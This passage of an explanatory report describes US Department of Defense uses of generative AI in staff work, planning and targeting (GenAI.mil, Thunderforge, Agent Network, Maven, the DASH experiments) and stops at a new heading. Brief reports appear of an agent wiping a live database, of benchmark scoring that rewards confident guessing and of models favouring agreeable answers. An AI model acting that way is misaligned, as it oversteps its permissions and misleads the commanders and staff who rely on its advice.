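# Generative AI in the US Department of Defense: decision support for warfighters and the limits on autonomous action

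## Background: generative models, the Department of Defense and how a military staff decides

The United States Department of Defense has offered generative models to its whole workforce and is bringing them into military planning, battle management and target selection. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, code, images or plans in response to a request. Most of the department's models are versions of commercial products from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Officials mostly describe the military uses as decision support, in which software gathers, summarises or ranks information, or proposes options, and a person decides. Knowing how the models work and how a military staff reaches a decision helps in judging that description.

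The department's legal name is "Department of Defense". Since September 2025 it has also used "Department of War" as a secondary title, under an executive order that the Federal Register printed as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The order leaves the legal name in force until Congress changes it, which Congress has not done. Cole reported in December that the final House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both left out the renaming, although earlier versions had included it (*Competing defense bills emerge*, 2026).

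### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the systems covered in this report are large language models. Such a model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many of the newest models write long intermediate working before the visible answer, which makes them much better at hard problems, but they generate this working in the same way, one token at a time.

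The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which the developer sets in two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again, using examples and ratings of good answers, so that the model follows instructions rather than just continuing the text. Neither stage gives the model a table of facts to look up. The model usually reproduces facts correctly if the training text repeats them often, but it is less reliable on facts that the text mentions once or never.

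The software normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, which is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness, but rewording the question or adding a document to the input will still shift the probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

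Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them first to pretraining. They argue that producing valid statements is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because a model that can produce them can also be used to judge them. From this they derive that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. This leaves out two correction terms, which are negligible when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, validity is easy to judge and errors are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least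 a fifth of birthdays.

A military staff uses many facts that, like a person's birthday, can't be inferred from general patterns, such as the load limit of a particular bridge or the number of working tanks in a battalion on Tuesday morning. Most of these facts never appeared in any training text.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the scoring of tests discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average and a blank scores zero, so developers who tune their models to the tests tune them towards guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring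 of the main tests so that it no longer penalises abstention.

Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so post-training on their ratings also rewards confidence. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). That bias is a drawback in a staff tool, because much of a staff's value lies in telling a commander when a plan will not work.

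It is unclear how far hallucination can be reduced. The same review cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, though that proof implies little about the error rate on the inputs a staff officer would type. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, describes models as systematically overconfident. Both can be true, because a model may assign lower confidence to its less reliable answers and still assign too much to all of them. Newer models hallucinate less often than those of early 2025, but their false answers still read as smoothly as their true ones, so users cannot judge accuracy by tone.

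### Adding documents and tools

Retrieval is the usual way to supply facts a model lacks. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents, such as a brigade's reports from the past week, and adds the best-matching passages to the input along with the question. The input can then include this morning's tank count, and the user can check the passage. Retrieval can also introduce new errors. The search can miss the right report or return last month's, and the model can still contradict the text it has been given. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the question. They say their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval.

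An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools, so it can carry out a series of steps as well as answer questions. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to query a database, run code or send a message. Ordinary software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. These steps repeat until the task is finished or a limit is reached.

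Small error rates matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's errors can compound over many steps. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a ten-step task comes out right only about 60 percent of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, since good agents catch many of their own errors. An agent may also send a wrong message before anyone notices the error, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it. This second problem is harder to engineer away. What an agent can do depends on the tools people connect to it and the permissions they grant.

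### Who decides in the US military

The department has more than 2.8 million service members and civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on its organisation, but the chain of command for operations is short. Another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026), on command and control, describes it as running from the President to the Secretary of Defense, who is a civilian, and then to the heads of the combatant commands. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the President's principal military adviser and may pass orders along, but commands no forces.

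The Department of Defense has eleven combatant commands, each led by a four-star general or admiral. Seven cover a geographic area, as Central Command does for most of the Middle East, and four cover a function, such as transport or cyber operations. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments organise, train and equip forces and provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct operations. One of these departments can therefore buy software that a combatant command later uses in a war.

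Congress wrote the present arrangement into law in 1986. Some observers had blamed the failed 1980 hostage rescue in Iran and the troubled Marine deployment to Beirut on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

Lower levels of command divide the work in a similar way. A commander decides and answers for the outcome, and staff officers for intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions prepare the decision. Both work from doctrine, the military's written methods. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations".

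### From mission to order

Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's older field manual *Staff Organization and Operations* sets out seven steps that are still in use, and joint staffs follow a similar process. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, about four thousand soldiers, to take a bridge by dawn on Thursday.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff collects maps, reports and the division's plan, and the commander divides up the remaining time. Army planners try to use no more than a third of it themselves, because the units below them have to plan as well.
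2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires, including tasks nobody wrote down, such as clearing mines from the approach road. It lists the forces and supplies available, what the enemy will probably do, and what it still needs to find out.
3. Course of action development. The staff drafts several candidate plans that differ in more than detail: an assault straight at the bridge, say, and a crossing at a ford five kilometres upstream.
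4. Course of action analysis, or wargaming. The staff plays each plan through, move and countermove, with an officer taking the enemy's part. This is where somebody discovers that the ford is too soft for tanks.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the surviving plans on criteria such as speed and expected losses, and recommends one.
6. Course of action approval. The commander accepts the recommendation, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
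7. Orders production. The staff turns the chosen plan into a written order, with annexes and maps, on which the units then act.

Most of this work is reading, writing and arguing under time pressure, so it is easy to see why a language model appeals. Some staffs also do it better than others. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduces an Army handbook meant to reverse "negative" trends observed in exercises, and reports that staffs did better when they had practised the process beforehand. That observation can support either side of an argument about AI. A tired or undertrained staff has the most to gain from a machine's draft. But officers who only read a finished comparison may not learn why the plan avoids the ford, as they would have by arguing over it, and they will need to know if the bridge turns out to be down.

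### The targeting cycle

Military staffs choose what to strike through a separate procedure, the targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain. It runs at two speeds. For strikes planned in advance, a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide lists six phases: the commander states the objectives; the staff develops and ranks targets; the staff analyses which weapons or other means could affect them; the commander decides and assigns forces; the assigned units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Much of the work comes before the commander's decision, when analysts have to confirm that a building is what they think it is, check it against lists of protected sites such as hospitals, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.

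Some targets appear during an operation and can be struck only for a short time, such as a missile launcher that has just left a tunnel. For these, the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Joint Targeting* (2018) gives a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage. The U.S. Army targeting manual adds "assess" at the end. Finding means detecting a possible target, and fixing means identifying it and determining its location. Operators then track it while others carry out the fourth step, "target", in which they choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval. This step includes the decision to strike. The whole sequence may have to be completed within minutes.

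### Which model on which network

A staff's choice of model for each of these steps is limited because the information involved sits on separate networks. The US government classifies sensitive information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records, falls below those levels, but law or policy still protects it. The department rates the cloud systems that hold its data by "impact level" (IL). IL5 systems may hold controlled unclassified information, and IL6 systems hold secret data. IL7 is a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

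GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its general workforce, is on the unclassified side. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that its first model, Google's Gemini, was cleared for IL5. The higher levels took longer to open. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven, Palantir's military software toolkit, when the department announced in May 2026 that eight other companies would deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the eight but gives no date for when staffs would have the models.

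An officer can use an IL5 model to redraft a training schedule or summarise a regulation, but may not paste in a secret intelligence report. Planning for real operations relies heavily on such reports, and targeting relies on them even more. A model used for either must run at IL6 or above, and it can retrieve only documents stored on its network.

Formally, a commander or the commander's delegate approves the plan and the strike. A model could draft the mission analysis, play the enemy in the wargame or rank the targets, and an agent with the right permissions could send the order. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons notes that the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Most planning software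 is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. The open questions are which of these steps a model may inform, which it may carry out, and who is responsible for the result.

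## What generative models do in staff work, planning and targeting

The Department of Defense uses generative models mostly for office work. A smaller number of staff officers use them to draft and compare plans, or to interpret intelligence about possible targets. The models are much the same in each setting, but a bad answer does far more harm in targeting than in a memo.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

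GenAI.mil opened to service members, civilian employees and contractors on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. Many people learned of it from a pop-up on their government computers that read "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues had wondered whether it was the work of hackers. In a message quoted by Lopez, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the workforce to start using the platform at once and to treat AI as a "teammate".

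A user types a request and can attach files. The platform can search those files, search the web and carry out longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). It returns a draft, summary or answer, and the employee decides what to do with it. Typical tasks include summarizing policy documents, drafting and reviewing contract paperwork, and producing reports and checklists, all of which OpenAI intended for its model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*.

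The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced in June that it was moving GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the platform. An employee can then ask about leave rules and get an answer drawn from the regulations. In November the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

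OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A dispute over limits on military use kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal. Adapting ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information took from February to August, about two months longer than an OpenAI official had expected in June. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted people to have the choice.

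Users can also build agents for particular tasks. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that users had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. By late June, CDAO counted hundreds of thousands. These totals are hard to interpret because an assistant that fills in travel forms may count the same as one that can change database records. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official at the department says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

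#### How many people use it

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users in its first two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop reported more than 1.2 million users in April, and CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million in May. In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day".

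Michael's 1.5 million was almost certainly a count of all users, although his words suggest daily users. Outlets reported it both ways. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users, while DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* and Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported 1.5 million users. CDAO put the number of people who had ever used the platform at just over 1.6 million in late June. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million had used it and about half a million seemed to do so nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. The May figures also included 57 million prompts, or about 44 per user in five and a half months, which is too few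 for every user to have been active daily.

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the platform's whole life. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same one on 2 July. Even the lower figure is more than half of the workforce, which Mazol put at three million.

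#### The claimed time savings

Michael said that an annual report to Congress would take staff 200 hours, or five if a model wrote the draft. Glassman described a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil to produce its report and called the report its best in five years.

Neither story is a measurement. Michael was speaking in the voice of an imagined employee, and Glassman did not name the report. It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft, which matters because a false figure in a report to Congress can create work for other people later. Glassman does not expect "cold, hard metrics" for the gains and compares them to those from replacing typewriters with word processors. Glassman has a fair point that such gains are hard to measure, but the department's evidence for them is still limited to usage counts and anecdotes.

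Some savings are still very likely, because these models are best at drafting and summarising, and Glassman's team had lost staff it could not replace. How well people use the tools is less certain. Michael said that 50,000 people, about one in thirty of the users he claimed, had signed up for training by June, and that there was a waiting list. A department task force also places technical experts in operational units, including the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*).

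### Drafting and comparing plans: Thunderforge

Planning staffs need the same reading and drafting done on a larger scale. Before planning a major operation, they have to collect unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the load limits of bridges and ports, and counts of supplies from ammunition to spare parts. Much of this information is stored in old computer systems that cannot exchange data, and staff officers spend hundreds of hours compiling it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

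Thunderforge is a prototype meant to shorten that work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, awarded the contract to Scale AI in March 2025. The design combines language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with data-sharing software from the weapons maker Anduril. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software that summarises large volumes of information, drafts plans and orders, wargames courses of action and compares their advantages and risks.

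In Thunderforge, several AI agents work on a plan at once, each looking for weaknesses from the standpoint of a different part of the military, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, while the project was at an early stage. The test was part of the command's annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, as Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) had reported beforehand.

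#### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are invented, but each step uses a function that the Defense Innovation Unit asked for. A headquarters receives orders to deliver a brigade of 4,000 soldiers and 900 vehicles to an allied island by the end of day 10, ready to defend the airfield.

A planner enters the mission statement and the commander's criteria, which are getting the whole brigade to the island on time, getting some soldiers to the airfield as early as possible, and using few escort ships. The model lists the tasks that the higher headquarters' order states or implies, such as the implied task of finding fuel on the island. It then retrieves planning data from the logistics databases. Ships need three days to reach the island's north port and four to reach the south port, and the north port can unload 150 vehicles a day, compared with 60 at the south port.

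The model drafts three courses of action from this. A simulation program calculates the timings, which is safer than having the language model do the arithmetic. Another agent plays the enemy and closes the north port for all of day 6.

| Course of action | Brigade complete | Complete if the north port closes for a day | First soldiers at the airfield | Escort ships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
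| 1. Ship everything to the north port | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 4 | 4 |
| 2. Send 660 vehicles to the north port and 240 to the south port | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 4 | 7 |
| 3. Fly 1,000 soldiers and 60 light vehicles in first, ship the rest to the north port | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 2 | 4 |

All three plans meet the deadline, even after the enemy's move. The model recommends the third, which gets soldiers to the airfield two days sooner without extra escorts, and drafts a page explaining why. The model's role here is advisory, because the planners review the page, the commander chooses the plan, and nothing moves until the headquarters issues an order.

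Suppose the unloading rate for the north port came from a survey made before one of its cranes broke, and the port can now handle only 90 vehicles a day. The first and third plans would then finish on day 13. Only the second could still meet the deadline, on day 10, and only if the staff sent more of the vehicles to the south port. The model retrieved a real record and reasoned correctly from it, so this error is not a hallucination. A logistics officer could find the mistake by phoning the port, but not by checking only the reasoning.

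The recommendation also depends on the criteria. The second plan would have ranked first if the commander had cared most about completing the brigade quickly. It might also have ranked first if another operation urgently needed the transport aircraft, a factor the table leaves out. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that algorithms can speed up the drafting of a campaign plan but cannot decide what deserves priority. A model will propose criteria if asked, but a staff that accepts them has given away part of the commander's decision, perhaps without noticing.

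In an Air Force experiment, software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, though not all of the plans would have worked, according to Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

### Watching for developments: Agent Network

A planner starts the Thunderforge process with a mission, whereas Agent Network, which the department launched on 25 June 2026, runs all the time. Its agents "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The named contractors are Palantir, which builds the Maven software, and Lumbra, a newer company whose product coordinates AI agents.

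Suppose a radar switches on near a border where the map shows none. An agent might match the signal to a satellite picture from the same morning, look up which aircraft are in range, and present two options, to watch the site or to prepare a strike. Previously, an analyst would have had to notice the signal and then ask several offices for the rest.

The department's announcement states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. CDAO's website describes it more broadly, as covering AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two descriptions are compatible if "execution" means helping people to carry out a strike they have approved. But an agent narrows what the commander will consider when it chooses which developments to report and which two or three options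 to attach, and the promise about selecting targets does not cover those earlier choices.

Defense One found outsiders divided over whether agents are ready for this work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, had argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, so it will fail at tasks that need more computation than that. The argument is sound for a single short answer but much weaker for an agent, which can write out many intermediate steps, or pass a hard calculation to a conventional program and read the result.

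Illia Pashkov, who founded the AI company SINT Labs, thinks the agents are capable enough but worries about supervision. Pashkov has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also cites a company whose agent wiped a live database. Pashkov sees the danger as a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for the decision. That worry applies to Agent Network more than Sikka's does, because nobody can read all the feeds it scans, and a commander would learn only from another source that it had left something out.

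### Intelligence and targeting: the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017, when the department had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner. The project led to a software platform, the Maven Smart System. The fullest public account of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. There are gaps in what the public knows because, according to Lawfare, the department has for years kept Project Maven exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests.

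#### The older parts

Much of Maven's speed comes from AI that is not generative. Computer-vision models, trained on example images to recognise kinds of objects, scan satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The platform shows the result on a map with other intelligence, the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects on the sensor feeds.

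An image model of this kind returns a label and a position. It can mislabel a bus as a missile launcher, but it cannot write a persuasive argument for that label.

#### What a language model adds

Language models came later, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes tools in it that let users analyse documents they upload, set up assistants with access to an organisation's data, and build new functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, using a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search.

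In targeting, generative models mainly let intelligence officers ask questions in ordinary language and find patterns across many detections. Suppose image models have labelled 3,000 trucks in two weeks of pictures, and an officer asks which buildings receive trucks only at night. The language model could search the detections, identify two warehouses that fit, note that the pattern resembles ammunition resupply, and propose another drone flight to check. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can process thousands of detections in this way. He said they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

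This moves the machine from detection to interpretation. An analyst can check "Truck, 02:14, at this position" against the picture, but "Ammunition resupply" is an inference, and the evidence for it may lie across hundreds of pictures that no analyst has time to open. The officer could ask for the underlying detections, look at a sample and consider whether deliveries to a bakery would show the same pattern. How often officers do so in practice doesn't depend only on whether the software lets them.

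Maven's best-documented gain in targeting probably owes little to language models. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to work on classified networks, and Palantir announced its plan to bring Claude there only in November 2024. The gain came mostly from image recognition and from putting scattered data on one screen. The only figure for language models comes from an unnamed official, who told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

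CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that the platform brings the data together and lets people validate labels quickly. This shows that analysts can check carefully at higher speed, but not that they do. The exercise result measures output per person, which would also rise if analysts checked less.

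#### How far it has spread

Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Every combatant command uses it. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered in March that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at all levels of the commands its order covers (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

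Maven is also taking on more functions. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in September that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, and that the department was adding readiness, supply-chain and budget data. The war with Iran had shown that the department lacked a good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). These additions make planning software harder to distinguish from targeting software, since an officer may soon use one platform to count missiles, compare plans and order a strike.

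### Use in Iran and Venezuela

Officials have confirmed on the record that the military used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Stanley said it had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Stanley did not break down how Maven helped, which could range from finding a target to displaying it on a map. The total therefore indicates the scale of the campaign, but not how many strikes depended on image recognition, let alone a language model.

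Michael gave a narrower account in June. He said that a group of specialists still drew up the target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could help decide when to hit a target that somebody else had selected, given the weather, the positions of American and allied forces and the risk of friendly fire.

Michael's assurance is hard to reconcile with Stanley, who in March had described Maven as taking users from identifying a target to acting on it, "all from one system". Perhaps Michael meant the lists that specialists prepare before a campaign, while Stanley was also describing targets that appear during the fighting. Or by "AI" Michael may have meant generative AI, as people now often do, and not the image models that have marked objects for analysts for years. Either way, the assurance is narrower than it sounds, because specialists who choose from objects an image model has marked are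 not working independently of AI in the ordinary sense.

Press reports summarised by CSIS cite unnamed sources who say the military used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. CSIS does not say what Claude did in either operation.

In the Iran case, there is good evidence that Claude was at least available. Officials confirm that commanders used Maven, CSIS states that Anthropic's models powered Maven's language functions, and Michael complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on classified systems. Someone on those staffs very likely asked Claude a question, but it is unknown whether any answer affected the choice of a target. The evidence for Venezuela is weaker, since even the system involved is unidentified.

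Agent Network probably played no part in the strikes that Stanley counted, because a ceasefire with Iran was in place by late April, two months before the department launched the project.

### Models for classified networks

In May 2026 the department made agreements with eight companies to provide AI for secret and more highly classified networks, partly because it had depended on a single supplier. By then it was in open conflict with Anthropic and had ordered its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Replacing Claude was slow. Michael said that classified systems need a lot of integration, so he could not simply "turn on a few other models".

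The agreements give companies a route onto the networks, but that does not mean their models are in use there. CSIS found it unclear which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had said in March only that its products would "probably" work with other language models in future. Four months after the agreements, Mazol said the department was "going to proliferate" the leading models to its secret and top secret networks, and to closed programmes under further restrictions.

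When the models arrive, staffs will be able to put real operational reports into the kind of tool that already drafts their travel paperwork. An officer could ask for a summary of last night's intelligence, and a planner could run the island example with actual ports and ships. The department doesn't yet have enough computers for this. Michael said classified work cannot run in an ordinary commercial data centre because it needs a specialised cloud cut off from other systems. The department has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for a programme called AI Arsenal, which would pay for supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. Until there is enough capacity, headquarters will have to ration it, and Stanley is already urging the department to match the size of each model to its task. A smaller model is cheaper to run and often good enough for summarising a report, but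 it may be a poor choice for judging whether night-time trucks are carrying ammunition.

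## How good the models' military advice is

Military advice can be good in four separate ways. It is correct if the facts and inferences behind it are true. It is feasible if the available forces could carry it out with the time, fuel and weapons they have. It is consistent if the same question gets the same answer when it is repeated or slightly reworded. It is transparent about gaps if it shows which facts are missing, out of date or guessed.

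A plan can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the invented case of the brigade bound for an island, the model's advice would probably have been consistent, because a rerun would have found the same old survey of the north port and recommended the same plan. But the plan was neither correct nor feasible, because a crane had broken since the survey. If the model had printed the survey's date beside the unloading rate, the plan would still have been wrong, but a logistics officer would have known to check the rate.

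The public evidence covers the four properties unevenly. The Air Force has mainly tested whether plans are feasible. Academic researchers have mostly studied crises with no correct answer and measured how readily models choose force. The best evidence on consistency comes from a test unrelated to war.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The closest thing to a public contest between military planners and software is DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write planning tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, then use the tools in a simulated fight.

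In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with software. The Air Force's initial analysis found that the software made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the staff did the unaided run first.

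DASH-2, in July, set the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. The 400-fold speed-up came from this test. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Freedberg reported that the errors in the unworkable plans were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a plan reads well, so a reviewer would have to know the weapon and check the forecast to spot the error.

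The Air Force's own summary was more positive. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single fix to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, said the speed-up was sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. His figure is far below the other officer's 400, probably because they were timing different things.

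Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 90 of those 300 would be unusable. The tools ranked the plans because a crew in a hurry would read only the top few. The share of those top plans that were sound matters much more than the total, but the Air Force has not published that share.

#### The 97 percent result

During DASH-3 in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. They took about 19 minutes per course of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best software tool took under a minute and reached 97 percent, according to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

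Ohlund supplied most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their training. Most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to learn about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents and remember them under stress. The software had the same documents, but the company behind the winning tool had first "normalized all the data" and reworked every spreadsheet so its program could use it.

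The result still has value despite the participants' inexperience, because air planners in a real war would also have to deal with ships, satellites and jammers they had never worked with. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop after DASH-2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the tools had made him think of options he would otherwise have missed. Software that fills that gap is useful even if an experienced joint staff would have done better.

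The clean data is a bigger problem, because no real headquarters will have spent days tidying its old databases for one program. The tools had also handled weather badly in DASH-2, but the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include it, so people announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent score therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the earlier fault. It is also the best tool's score, and neither account gives the other tools' scores or explains who judged viability.

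Ohlund thought none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and pointed out that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had started out sceptical, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which is probably a fair summary of what DASH found.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, published in September 2026, describes a later experiment in the series. A Space Force member led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each run as it happened, but the account gives no figures for speed or viability.

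#### Were these generative models?

It is unclear how much of this applies to generative models. Breaking Defense described the tools in the first experiment as "agentic AI". Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations in DASH-3 and mentioned language models as a particular risk, but the Air Force has not said which tools contained one. Conventional software can match weapons to targets by searching through combinations and ranking them. An output of 300 ranked solutions per problem looks more like the result of such a search than like plans written by a language model. A tool could also combine the two, with a language model reading the briefing and a search program building the plans.

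DASH is good evidence that software can help air planners under time pressure. It is weak evidence about the models on GenAI.mil.

### Plans that language models certainly wrote

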